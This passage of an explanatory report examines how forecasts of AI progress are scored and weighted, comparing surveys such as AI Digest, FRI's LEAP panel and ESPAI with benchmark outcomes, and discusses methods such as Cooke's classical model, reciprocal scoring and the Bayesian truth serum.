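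Suppose that, for the expert with 16 hits in 20, eight answers fell within the interval on each side of the median, two fell below the interval and two fell above it. The mismatch is then 1.8 and the statistical accuracy is 0.62. If all four misses were above the interval instead, the mismatch is 7.3 and the accuracy drops to 0.06. Misses all on one side are stronger evidence of a faulty forecast than misses split evenly, but a count of hits doesn't distinguish the two cases.

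The model also gives each expert an information score, which is higher for narrower distributions. Doubling this score roughly means halving the width of the 90% interval. An expert's weight is their accuracy score times their information score, or zero if their accuracy score falls below a cut-off. The combined forecast is a vertical average of the experts' distributions using these weights, and the organisers choose the cut-off that gives it the best score on the test questions. Accuracy affects the weights much more than information does, because the best and worst experts in a study usually differ in accuracy score by a factor of 10,000 or more. *Classical Model Performance Measures and Combination* reports that only 140 of 530 experts in studies since 2006 would pass a conventional calibration test at the 5% level.

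Weights chosen to fit the test questions will make the result look good on those questions. Clemen (2008), in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, asked how the model performs on questions that weren't used to set the weights, and whether it rewards honesty on each question. The model guarantees only that experts maximise their score in the long run by stating their true beliefs. The dispute over performance on new questions lasted longer.

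Performance weights are best tested against the quantities being forecast, but those values seldom become known. Researchers have therefore used test questions with known answers, hiding some, setting the weights with the rest, and scoring the weighted forecasts on the hidden ones. Clemen hid one question at a time in 14 studies, and performance weights beat equal weights in nine, which could easily be luck. Lin and Cheng found a significant advantage for performance weights across 28 studies, but later found no significant difference across 40.

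Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, argue that hiding one question at a time is biased against performance weights. Removing a question raises the weight of the experts who did badly on it, which gives them more influence on the prediction for that question. This matters when there are few questions, since Cooke (2008) found that removing one of ten could change the combined forecast's calibration score by a factor of two or three. Colson and Cooke set the weights with 80% of the questions and tested them on the remaining 20%, over many splits. Performance weights did better in 26 of 33 studies. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, extended the set to 49 studies, and performance weights did better in 42.

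Those wins are for the product of statistical accuracy and information. On statistical accuracy alone, performance weights did worse, averaging 0.43 compared with 0.54 for equal weights. A perfectly calibrated forecaster would average 0.5, so neither result is bad. The performance-weighted forecasts were much narrower but modestly less calibrated, which suits someone who needs a usable range better than someone who mainly fears an extreme outcome falling outside it.

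For single best guesses, pooling the experts' distributions mattered more than how the experts were weighted, as in the comparison of 49 panels described earlier. Using a measure less sensitive to very large errors, Cooke and colleagues found that a plain average of the experts' medians had errors 65% larger than the median of the performance-weighted distribution, and 46% larger than the median of the equally weighted one. The equally weighted median's errors were only about 13% larger than those of the performance-weighted median.

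Cooke and colleagues found strong evidence that some experts are consistently better than others. When they randomly reassigned answers among each panel's members, the shuffled panels almost never showed differences between experts as large as the real ones. A panel forecasting AI capabilities could apply Cooke's model using test questions about benchmark results due within months, but an expert who does well on those may be no better than others at forecasting dates decades away.

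### The score of an average and the spread around it

The identity that earlier set a minimum for how wrong disagreeing forecasters must be also shows what they gain from averaging. It follows from the same algebra as the variance of the pool. For forecasts fᵢ with mean f and an outcome y, it can be rearranged as

(f − y)² = average of (fᵢ − y)² − variance of the forecasts

Three people give an event probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, and the event happens. Their Brier scores are 0.64, 0.25 and 0.04, with an average of 0.31. The variance of the forecasts is (0.09 + 0 + 0.09)/3, or 0.06. The mean forecast of 0.5 scores 0.25, which equals the average score minus the variance (0.31 − 0.06).

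The mean forecast's Brier score can therefore never be worse than the average of the individual scores, though it can easily be worse than the best individual score, which was 0.04 here. The median forecast can score worse than the average. If the forecasts are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9 and the event happens, the individual scores average 0.54 and the mean forecast scores 0.40, but the median scores 0.81.

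The variance measures how much the group gained from averaging, not how accurate the average is. Forecasts of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7 have a variance of 0.06 whether or not the event happens, but their mean scores 0.36 if it happens and 0.16 if it doesn't. If all three people say 0.05, the variance is zero and the group gains nothing from averaging, but it scores 0.0025 if the event doesn't happen and 0.90 if it does.

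## How recent AI forecasts compare with what happened

Scoring forecasts and testing their coverage require known outcomes, and most of the outcomes available for AI forecasts come from questions with horizons of three years or less. The fullest set comes from AI Digest's survey about 2025, in which all respondents forecast the same year-end results.

### Seven quantities at the end of 2025

Binksmith and colleagues collected the answers between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. Each aggregate is the median of the respondents' median forecasts, according to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. Respondents could add an 80% interval to each forecast, and between 35% and 39% gave a usable one. Epoch AI, a research institute that helped analyse the results, counted how many of these intervals contained the outcome.

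The RE-Bench benchmark tests AI systems on open-ended machine-learning problems, on which an expert's reference solution scores 1. SWE-bench Verified tests them on fixing real bugs in Python software, Cybench on tasks from professional hacking competitions, and OSWorld on simple computer tasks, such as adding page numbers to a document.

| Question for the end of 2025 | Respondents | Median | Result | 80% intervals that held the result |
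|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 380 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% of 149 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 378 | 88% | 80.9% | 87% of 146 |
| Cybench | 345 | 62% | 82% | 70% of 130 |
| OSWorld | 352 | 60% | 72.6% | 86% of 127 |
| FrontierMath | 353 | 40% | 40.7% | 77% of 132 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | 317 | $16bn | $30.4bn | 58% of 111 |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the top national problem | 317 | 2% | 0.625% | 73% of 111 |

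Five of the seven medians were too low and two were too high. If medians were equally likely to be too low or too high, at least five of seven would be too low 23% of the time, so the count alone is weak evidence of a bias. The errors varied widely in size. The RE-Bench and FrontierMath medians were almost exact, while the revenue median was little more than half the true figure.

The intervals did better than the medians. Across the seven questions, 702 of 906 intervals (77%) contained the result, close to the intended 80%. On every question, more than half of the intervals contained the result, so at least half of the lower ends were at or below it and at least half of the upper ends were at or above it. If AI Digest had printed a band from the median lower end to the median upper end, it would therefore have contained all seven results, including the revenue figure. OSWorld is a possible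 exception, because Epoch AI raised its result from 66.3% to 72.6% after publishing the analysis, and the 86% may be based on the lower number.

A reader who saw only "$16 billion" could not have known that most of the people who gave a range considered $30 billion possible. On this evidence, respondents' uncertainty was about the right size, but seven results provide only seven tests, regardless of how many people forecast each one.

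The FrontierMath median makes the forecasters look more skilful than they were. OpenAI announced o3 while the survey was open, after 138 of the 413 people on the final leaderboard had answered. The median of the early answers was below o3's reported 24%, and the median of the later answers was about 10% too high. The combined figure of 40% was close to the result because the organisers pooled early answers that were too low with a larger number of later answers that were too high. Publishing the two medians separately would have shown readers more about how forecasters react to news.

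AI Digest recruited its respondents mainly through X and its newsletter. Half of them expected HLMI by 2030, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that it would lead to extremely bad outcomes. These beliefs made little difference to accuracy. Leaderboard scores ran from about −6 to 2, with higher scores better. On the benchmark questions, respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 averaged −0.014 and the others +0.059, a difference well within chance. The AI Futures Project remarks that accurate benchmark forecasts from a group with a 2030 median would "naively" put HLMI on track for 2030. But respondents who expected HLMI later forecast the benchmarks just as well, so the scores aren't evidence for either date.

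### A verdict that depends on one question

The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise the risk ratings of its models. The median respondent gave a 60% chance of a higher rating for cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy, 40% for persuasion, and 30% for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons (CBRN). OpenAI raised the ratings for cybersecurity and model autonomy. Then, in April 2025, it replaced the rating system, dropping persuasion and changing how it tracked biological and chemical risks.

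Binksmith and colleagues announced in May 2025 that the CBRN question could no longer be resolved and would count as ambiguous. Epoch AI later counted it as a "yes" because GPT-5.2 seemed to have met the original description, which included giving meaningful help to people with only basic training.

If CBRN counts as a "yes", the three medians have an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% each time. Without it, the average is 0.14. Whether the group showed any skill on these questions therefore depends on one ruling, made after the company had changed its categories. An organiser can say beforehand how a question will be resolved if the company rewrites its policy.

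### Experts against superforecasters

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked 169 people to forecast AI, climate technology, nuclear weapons and other subjects. They included experts and superforecasters, so the two groups can be compared directly. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* summarises a September 2025 report on the 38 questions, out of 172, that had resolved. The AI questions covered the International Mathematical Olympiad and three benchmarks: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (exam questions from many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). The table shows the probability each group had given to what then happened.

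| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off on every question. If the four outcomes are treated as independent, multiplying their ratios shows that they were about 65 times as likely under the experts' probabilities as under the superforecasters'. But a single advance in language models could have produced all four. If they count as one question, the evidence favours the experts by a factor of between two and four.

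Experts also expected more progress than superforecasters did in climate technology, where both groups were too optimistic. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, compared with median forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with median forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. The AI and climate experts were different people, but both sets of experts leaned towards predicting fast progress in their own subject. Part of the AI experts' advantage may come from this tendency, which happened to suit a period of fast AI progress, rather than from better judgement about AI.

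Across all resolved questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups in the tournament was 0.18 standard deviations, while a sample of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts, a much larger difference than the one between the groups. Even the median was no more accurate than an algorithm that extended the current trend. FRI's explanation is that many questions were about rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly.

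*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) recounts that forecasters in 2021 expected the best model to score 12.7% on MATH by June 2022, and that many of them thought a score above 20% extremely unlikely. These forecasts were far too low. In a follow-up contest for 2023, forecasters' predictions were again too low, and experts' predictions were even lower. Experts have therefore made better AI forecasts than others in one comparison and worse ones in another.

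### LEAP forecasts that benchmarks soon overtook

Few LEAP questions have reached their resolution dates, but some scores have already passed the panel's medians. In the wave that ran from 20 November to 20 December 2025, the panel forecast the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* gives an expert median of 14% for 2026 and 33% for the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, GPT-5.2 scored 33%, matching the experts' median for the end of 2030.

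The problems change every quarter, so a later set might be harder and produce lower scores. Lower scores later can't make the median forecast correct, because the question asks for the best result and FRI has said that it will resolve at 33% or more. But the differences between sets do affect what can be inferred about the experts from the miss. A reader commenting on FRI's post pointed out that GPT-5.2 solved five problems in a set of only 15 hard ones. Each problem is worth almost seven percentage points, so the median forecast of 14% is about two problems. A model able to solve 14% of such problems in general would solve five or more out of 15 about 5% of the time. At least one such lucky score is considerably more likely when several models try several sets, and the question counts only the best score.

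In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) gives a higher score for the same benchmark, 53% by the end of 2025. On a set of 15 problems, that would mean eight were solved, which would be unlikely to happen by chance if the experts had been right. FRI reports only the 33% score, and the two scores may come from different problem sets.

Todd writes about AI and sits on the LEAP panel, so he could compare his own forecasts with those of the other groups. He had expected the best FrontierMath score to be 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. It was about 40% at the end of 2025, and he puts it at 94% in September 2026. Murphy and colleagues report that the median expert had forecast 75% for 2030 and the median member of the public 50%. Fewer than a quarter of the experts had given a median of 90% or more, so 94% is above the middle half of their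 medians. If the benchmark stays the same, the best score in 2030 can't be lower than that.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* describes a June 2026 update to the benchmark that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. If some of the old answer keys were wrong, a model would have lost marks for correct solutions, and 94% on the repaired set would correspond to a lower score on the set the panel was asked about. That score would fall below 75% only if more than a fifth of the old problems were impossible to get right, assuming models solve those problems as often as the others. This is possible but not certain, because the 42% includes errors of every kind. The expert median was probably too low even on the old set, but it is uncertain by how much.

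The forecasts for METR's time horizon have held up somewhat better. The median forecast for the end of 2026, measured as task length at 80% success, was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public, up from an actual 1.5 hours when the survey opened. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, with a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. That exceeded the public's median but not the other two, and Forecasting Research Institute notes that more than seven months of the year remained. Todd's remark that AI had already reached the three hours "most" people expected is therefore true only if one rounds down the experts' median. He forecast 6 hours, with a range from about 5 to 9.

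Forecasts of METR's other measure, the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, began to look too low sooner. In a prediction market, *Best AI time horizon by August 2026, per METR?*, the probability of a horizon of 16 hours or more was at one point 15%. In May 2026, METR estimated Mythos's horizon at 16 hours or more, but warned that its tasks can't measure such long horizons reliably. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a forecaster said that a forecast made a month earlier was already too low. The forecaster had expected 24 hours by the end of 2026, with a 20% chance of less than about 15, when the best model's horizon was about five hours.

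### The Millennium Prize question

In August and September 2025, LEAP asked experts how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven mathematical problems chosen by the Clay Mathematics Institute in 2000. Mathematicians have solved one of the seven. For 2030, the 277 experts gave a median probability of 20%, with an interquartile range (IQR) of 10% to 50%. For 2027, the median was 10% and the IQR was 3% to 20%.

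In September 2026, OpenAI announced that an AI model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. If the proof is right, almost no one expected it so soon. According to Todd, the latest ESPAI gave a median date of about 2054 for a comparable milestone, and he himself had given a 7% chance by December 2027. As of late October, mathematicians had not formally validated the result, and Todd expects that validation could take several years.

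The forecasts can't be scored until the questions resolve, and low forecasts might score well even if AI has found a correct proof by then. Murphy and colleagues count the answer as "yes" only if the Clay Institute credibly reports that a solution exists. If people found the solution with AI's help, most of a panel of five mathematicians must also agree that the AI's part was original, important and probably indispensable. The institute waits at least two years after publication before it awards a prize, and the only prize so far took more than seven. Many of the experts who gave low probabilities for 2027 and 2030 mentioned this delay. Someone could have expected AI to find a proof in 2026 and still reasonably have answered 5% for 2027.

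An IQR can't contain the outcome of a yes-or-no question, because the outcome is 0 or 1 and the experts' probabilities lie in between. Forecasts can be compared fairly only by scoring them. If the 2030 question resolves "yes", the median of 20% gets a Brier score of 0.64, while an expert at the upper quartile, with 50%, gets 0.25. If it resolves "no", the median gets 0.04 and the expert still gets 0.25. A single result would be little evidence of how well calibrated the panel is.

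### Forecasts that came too early

The heads of AI companies have mostly erred in the other direction. In January 2025, Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, said that his company was close to solving a Millennium Prize Problem and that people would see the result within a year or a year and a half. Many LEAP respondents with high forecasts treated this as strong evidence. The year and a half ended in July 2026 with no known solution from DeepMind. OpenAI's claim about the same problem came two months later, so Hassabis was nearly right about the date, although the claim came from a different company.

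Todd concludes that company leaders were "only a little" too optimistic, and suggests reading their "six months" as six to 18 months. The upper end is three times the stated period. In the same proportion, a prediction of human-level AI in two years would become a range of two to six years, a difference that matters for planning. Murphy and colleagues list such predictions from company leaders for dates between 2026 and 2029, most of which have not yet arrived.

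The *AI 2027* scenario was also too fast overall. Todd reports that events have moved at 70% to 90% of its pace, which makes it one of the most accurate forecasts he compares. Its individual predictions erred in both directions. It predicted that the leading AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. But the AI Futures Project gave a low grade to its own prediction of how much AI would speed up programmers, which surprised at least one reader who had felt a large speed-up at work.

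Some of the project's staff made the same kind of error in the 2025 survey. Jonas Vollmer came 10th of 413, Thomas Larsen 16th and Daniel Kokotajlo 41st. Vollmer did worst on SWE-bench Verified and the other two on RE-Bench, in each case because they expected more progress than occurred. The staff as a whole probably did worse than these ranks suggest, since the ranks include only those who agreed to be named. Eli Lifland stayed anonymous on the leaderboard because he chose the scoring method and ruled on the outcomes.

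Well-informed people can overestimate the pace of progress even on a benchmark they know closely. Epoch AI's analyst had expected scores on FrontierMath, which Epoch AI created, to clearly pass 50% in 2025, and thought 75% was a reasonable forecast. The analyst reasoned that models could soon solve most of the graduate-level problems, and blames the mistake partly on reading too much into o3's sudden jump from 2% to about 25%.

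Forecasts about society overshot more often than forecasts about test scores. Respondents to the 2025 survey expected public concern about technology to more than quadruple, but it rose by about 40% to 60%, depending on the starting period. *AI Expectations and Outcomes*, which uses US Census Bureau surveys from 2023 to 2026, finds that AI adoption by American businesses at first fell short of their own predictions, then briefly exceeded them, and has since stayed close to them. Businesses had an advantage over AI experts because they were predicting their own behaviour and could check the result every few months.

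### Errors that a whole panel shares

In three of the misses in these surveys, the organisers had given every respondent the same outdated number. AI Digest told its respondents that the best Cybench score was 35%, but Binksmith and colleagues later learned that a US government institute had already measured 45% for OpenAI's o1 model. The median respondent expected a gain of 27 points. Adding that gain to 45% would have produced a forecast of 72% and halved the error.

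The same survey listed the three companies' combined revenue as $4.7 billion, using an August 2024 figure for OpenAI. Epoch AI puts the total at the end of that year at about $6.4 billion. Many respondents reasoned that revenue would double or triple, but even tripling Epoch AI's figure gives only $19.2 billion. Revenue grew almost fivefold to $30.4 billion, which hardly anyone had expected, so the outdated OpenAI figure explains only a small part of the forecast error.

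LEAP's question about AI-assisted work hours used an outdated starting value of 2%. According to Todd, most panellists expected 4% by the end of 2025. The actual figure was 5.7%, so they underestimated the level. However, the midpoint of the revised estimate for late 2024 is 4.1%. If both figures come from the same series, the share rose by a factor of 1.4, and the panel overestimated growth by predicting a doubling.

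Readers could catch errors like these if the publisher printed the starting value and its date beside the median, for example "4% by the end of 2025, from 2% in late 2024". Requiring a minimum number of respondents would not reveal them.

Other shared errors come from the forecasters' own reasoning. Todd explains that in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, and that he often put his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also thought in percentage points, but on the low part of the curve, going from 2% to 4% takes about as much progress as going from 10% to 20%. Someone who extends a trend by adding two points at a time will therefore fall further behind every year. Careful people can easily make both mistakes, so a panel of hundreds can make them together.

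### Why early verdicts lean towards "too slow"

Todd mainly argues that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, that experts did better, and that only company leaders were too optimistic. FRI's tournament supports ranking experts above superforecasters. LEAP supports that ranking less clearly, because its experts and superforecasters usually give similar answers and the superforecasters were slightly ahead on METR's time horizon. The superforecasters also expected a model to complete eight-hour tasks with 80% success by 2028, two years earlier than the experts and nine years earlier than the public. The public's forecasts were lower on both METR questions and on FrontierMath, which fits Todd's account.

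His own record is less one-sided than his title suggests. By his count, three of his five forecasts were within his interval and two were much too slow. If he means the 50% intervals that LEAP collects, a well-calibrated forecaster should expect two or three hits out of five. Two of his three hits are provisional, since the questions about METR's horizon and company revenue don't resolve until the end of 2026. He expects that his median revenue forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies may turn out too high. Superforecasters had predicted $90 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic together, and the two had passed $100 billion by July.

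More generally, scoring forecasts before their deadlines can make forecasters look too cautious. The best score on a fixed benchmark can only rise, so a forecast for 2030 can be proved too low as soon as a model exceeds it, but it can't be proved too high until the end of 2030. Suppose a panel makes ten such forecasts, of which five will prove too low and five too high. In 2026, any that have already failed will be among the five low ones, so the panel will look consistently too cautious. LEAP's experts also predicted that self-driving cars would provide 20% of US ride-hailing trips in 2030, up from 0.27% at the end of 2024. If that forecast is far too high, the error can't be counted until the end of 2030.

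Surveys that resolve all their questions on one date avoid this bias, provided that they also publish the uninteresting results. AI Digest's set is the best example so far. Two of its medians were nearly exact, two were too high and three were clearly too low. The worst miss was on revenue rather than on what the models could do.

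## Judging forecasts whose outcomes are years away

LEAP's median date for AGI is 2050, so most of its forecasts on the subject will go unscored for decades. Some faults can be seen sooner, such as forecasts that contradict each other or change in ways anyone could have predicted. Organisers can also score forecasters on how well they predict each other's answers. None of these checks compares a forecast with what actually happens, so a forecast can pass them all and still be wrong.

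### Ranges that cannot all be right

In *You should forecast the future of AI*, the AI security researcher Carlini (2024) asked his readers roughly 30 questions. Half were yes-or-no questions. For the others, he asked for a range that the reader was 90% sure would contain the answer. If two readers' ranges for the same quantity don't overlap, at least one must miss the answer.

Suppose five readers answer 10–30 and five answer 60–90. At least five of the ten ranges will miss whatever the outcome, whereas calibrated readers would average one miss in ten. To check real answers this way, an analyst finds the value that lies inside the most ranges. The share of ranges containing that value is the highest hit rate the group can achieve.

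One such question is strong evidence of overconfidence but not proof. Calibrated forecasters can be unlucky on the same question, and half of them could miss on as many as one question in five if nobody missed on the other four. If the same split appears on question after question, luck can't explain it. The earlier comparison of disagreement among LEAP's members with their stated uncertainty relies on the same logic.

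The check can't identify which half of the readers is overconfident, and it can't detect a mistake they all make. If all ten readers answer 10–30 and the result is 80, every range misses, even though the answers looked consistent beforehand.

Contradictions also appear when organisers ask for the same probability in two formats. According to the forum post *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey*, FRI did this in 2023 with the chance of human extinction by 2100. The median was 5% when people answered with a percentage, but 1 in 15 million when they answered in the form "1 in X" and saw examples such as the odds of a lightning strike. The medians differ by a factor of 750,000, which is enough to show before 2100 that at least one is badly wrong, but not which is closer to the truth.

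### Revisions that nobody should be able to predict

A forecaster who expects to be more confident next year already has a reason to be more confident now. Today's probability should therefore equal the average of the probabilities the forecaster might hold later, weighted by their likelihood. Suppose someone gives a milestone a 40% chance by 2040 and is waiting for a test result. The result has a 25% chance of raising the forecast to 70% and a 75% chance of lowering it to 30%. The average is 0.25 × 70% + 0.75 × 30% = 40%. The forecast is more likely to fall than rise, but it would fall by only 10 percentage points, compared with a possible rise of 30.

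The rule covers probabilities and means for a fixed date, but not median arrival dates, which can drift predictably. Someone who gives a milestone a 4% chance of being reached in each year that it is still unmet has a median about 17 years away, and each year without the milestone moves that median a year later.

ESPAI's median dates have mostly moved the other way. Portfolio lists the dates for HLMI, and AI Impacts gives the number of respondents. For FAOL, the combined curve in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reached 50% at about 120 years, although the median of the individual answers was 100 years. Korzekwa and his co-authors give the FAOL dates for 2022 and 2023.

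| Survey | Respondents | Even odds of HLMI | Years away | Even odds of FAOL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 | about 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 37 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 18 | 2098 |

The HLMI date moved earlier in all three revisions. If each revision were equally likely to go either way, this would happen one time in eight, so it is weak evidence of a bias. The FAOL date moved almost three decades later, then 66 years earlier. Anyone who expected in 2022 that all of ESPAI's dates would keep moving in their previous direction would have been wrong about FAOL.

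The respondents also changed between surveys. In 2023, AI Impacts invited authors from six publication venues instead of the two it used in 2022, so new respondents could explain some of the 12-year jump in the HLMI date. Changes to the questions are a less likely cause, since AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes almost all of them as identical to those of 2016 and 2022.

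Real news probably explains much of the jump, since ChatGPT and GPT-4 appeared in the fourteen months between the two surveys. Felton (2024), in *Many Artificial Intelligence Researchers Think There's A Chance AI Could Destroy Humanity*, reports that the forecast date for AI to write a bestselling novel moved from after 2050 to slightly before 2030. Forecasts for other language tasks moved by similar amounts, while the forecast for truck driving moved only a little. A general change of mood, or more excitable respondents, would presumably have moved the truck driving forecast more.

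Even so, researchers may have reacted too slowly. A group that updates too little after each surprise will revise in the same direction again, as ESPAI's respondents did in 2024 when they moved the HLMI date another five years earlier. But progress during 2024 could also have justified that revision. A group's median can also move twice in the same direction without any member making a mistake, if half the experts learn of a result this year and the other half next year.

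Asking the same people again removes some of these doubts. In its survey of April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute repeated a question from the summer of 2025 about AI's impact on society by 2040. Participants answered on the Technological Richter Scale, devised by the forecaster Nate Silver, which puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' mean expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. About three-quarters of participants stayed within one level of their earlier forecast, while 15% moved up and 11% moved down by more than a level.

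This is a fairer test than ESPAI's medians because it uses a fixed date and a mean, but the 264 people together provide only one revision to judge. They had all lived through the same nine months of AI news, which could have led every careful forecaster to raise their estimate.

When experts answer many questions repeatedly, analysts can also check whether their forecasts move too much or too little. The uncertainty of a probability p can be measured as p(1 − p). If revisions are unpredictable, they are uncorrelated with one another, so the squared changes in a forecast should, on average, add up to the fall in its uncertainty.

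Someone who goes from 30% to 60% and back to 30% has squared changes of 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18, but their uncertainty is 0.21 at both the start and the end. Frequent swings like this indicate overreaction. Someone who climbs from 50% to 90% in four equal steps has squared changes totaling only 0.04, while their uncertainty falls by 0.16. Repeated climbs like this indicate that the forecaster takes in news too slowly. Someone who ignores all evidence and answers 30% every year passes the test, because their squared changes and their fall in uncertainty are both zero.

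### Scoring people against each other

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes a way to reward effort on questions that may never resolve. The organisers divide skilled forecasters into two groups that can't communicate. Each person predicts the other group's median forecast and is scored on how close the prediction comes. Because forecasters can't contact the other group, their best clue to what it will conclude is their own careful reasoning about the question.

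Karger and Monrad's team found that, on questions with known outcomes, people scored against each other were about as accurate as people scored against events. The team also had superforecasters estimate COVID-19 deaths under different policies. Nobody can fully check such estimates, because we can observe deaths only under the policy a country adopted.

If two groups are scored on how closely their forecasts match each other's, and both settle on 10% when the evidence supports 40%, everyone gets an almost perfect score. A member who knows about that evidence but expects the others to say 10% does best by also answering 10%. Under a squared-error score, an honest 40% would bring a penalty of 0.09. Well-known figures, such as ESPAI's latest date, make this worse because members can expect the other group to have seen them.

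Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian Truth Serum for Subjective Data*, rewards people for answers that turn out to be more common than the group expected. Each respondent chooses an answer and predicts what share of the group will choose each one. For someone who chose answer k, the score is

ln(xₖ / gₖ) + sum over all answers j of xⱼ × ln(yⱼ / xⱼ)

Here x is the share of respondents who chose an answer, g is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions of that share, and y is the respondent's prediction of it. The first part rewards answers that are more common than respondents predicted. The second part is zero if the respondent predicted the shares perfectly and negative otherwise.

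Suppose a survey asks 100 experts whether HLMI will exist by 2050. Every expert predicts that 25% of the group will say yes, but 40% do. The first part of the score gives each "yes" ln(0.40/0.25), or 0.47, and each "no" ln(0.60/0.75), or −0.22. The second part subtracts 0.05 from every expert's score.

Honesty raises an expert's expected score because people treat their own view as evidence about what others think. An expert who believes HLMI will arrive by 2050 will usually expect more "yes" answers than a sceptic does, and will therefore think the group's predictions of the number of "yes" answers are too low. The sceptic thinks the same about "no". Prelec proved that, in a large group whose members start from the same assumptions, each member gets the best expected score by answering honestly, as long as the others do too.

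People seem more willing to admit embarrassing truths under this method. John, Loewenstein and Prelec (2012) surveyed more than 2,000 psychologists for *Measuring the Prevalence of Questionable Research Practices With Incentives for Truth Telling*. Of those offered a truth-serum incentive, 1.7% admitted to falsifying data, compared with 0.6% of the others.

A related rule for finding correct answers, from *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017), selects the answer that is more popular than the group predicted. When asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, many people wrongly say yes and expect others to agree. Those who know it isn't expect to be outnumbered, so more people answer "no" than the group predicted. The rule made about a fifth fewer errors than a majority vote.

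A Bayesian truth serum asks respondents to predict each other's answers and gives higher scores to answers that are more common than predicted, so it can score forecasts before the outcome is known. This method works on questions about state capitals because some people know the answer, whereas nobody knows when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will arrive. It can show what experts believe about HLMI and whether a minority view is more common than they thought, but an honest group with a shared misconception will still get good scores.

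People can also find it hard to predict their peers' forecasts. Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, surveyed 67 people about computer systems capable of subjective experience. The median estimate of the chance that such systems would exist was 20% by 2030, 50% by 2050 and 65% by 2100. Participants also predicted each other's answers about timing. The AI researchers and policy experts reportedly predicted a group median of 32%, but the actual median was 50%.

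Reciprocal scoring would have rewarded an answer of 50% there, but a participant who believed 50% and shared the misjudgement about the group would have written 32%. The published forecast would then have been too low even as a summary of opinion. Caviola and Saad recruited many participants through digital-minds research groups and say their sample probably over-represents people who take the subject seriously, so the AI experts may simply have pictured a more sceptical group.

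Agreement between experts and outsiders doesn't show that a forecast is right either. Caviola and Saad cite a larger survey in which AI researchers and members of the American public both gave a 50% chance by 2050. Each group would have scored very well at predicting the other's answer, but observation may never resolve the question itself.

### A 23% share or a 23% chance

LEAP's scenario question also asked people to predict other people's answers. Respondents expected 23% of the panel to choose rapid progress, which FRI at first reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress. The forum post on LEAP's "major flaw" objects that an expert who is 51% sure that 30% of the panel will choose a scenario gives the same answer as one who is 99% sure. It compares this with elections, where a forecast that Joe Biden will win 55% of the vote doesn't mean he has a 55% chance of winning.

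One of the LEAP report's authors, replying in a personal capacity, defended the use of probabilities. They argued that the question relied on the wisdom of crowds, as reciprocal scoring does, and that a vote in 2030 would let FRI reward accurate answers. The author agreed to describe the scenarios as "best matching" and to explain more clearly that the question relied on the panel's own later judgement, but did not then agree to stop calling the results probabilities. FRI corrected the wording by 2 December 2025.

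Both sides are partly right, because an expected share sometimes equals a probability. The table shows two invented experts who would both report 23% if they gave the average share they expect.

| What the expert believes about the 2030 vote | Average share for "rapid" | Median share | Chance that "rapid" comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23% chance that everyone chooses it, otherwise nobody does | 23% | 0% | 23% |
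| Certainty that 23% will choose it and 49% will choose "moderate" | 23% | 23% | 0% |

The average expected share equals the probability of the scenario if the panel will be unanimous, but can be very far from that probability if the vote will be split. The answer also depends on whether people give an average or a median, since the first expert would write 0% if asked for the median share. A squared-error score would reward reporting the average and an absolute-error score would reward reporting the median, so FRI would need to tell respondents which score it will use.

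A split vote about 2030 seems likely, because people disagree so much about what AI could do in 2025. The FRI author wrote that some panellists thought the slow scenario had already happened in 2025. That scenario includes AI that can do about half of all freelance programming jobs of roughly eight hours, and household robots that can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes. The critic considers this scenario far too ambitious for the slowest option and points out that Metaculus didn't expect such robots until mid-2032.

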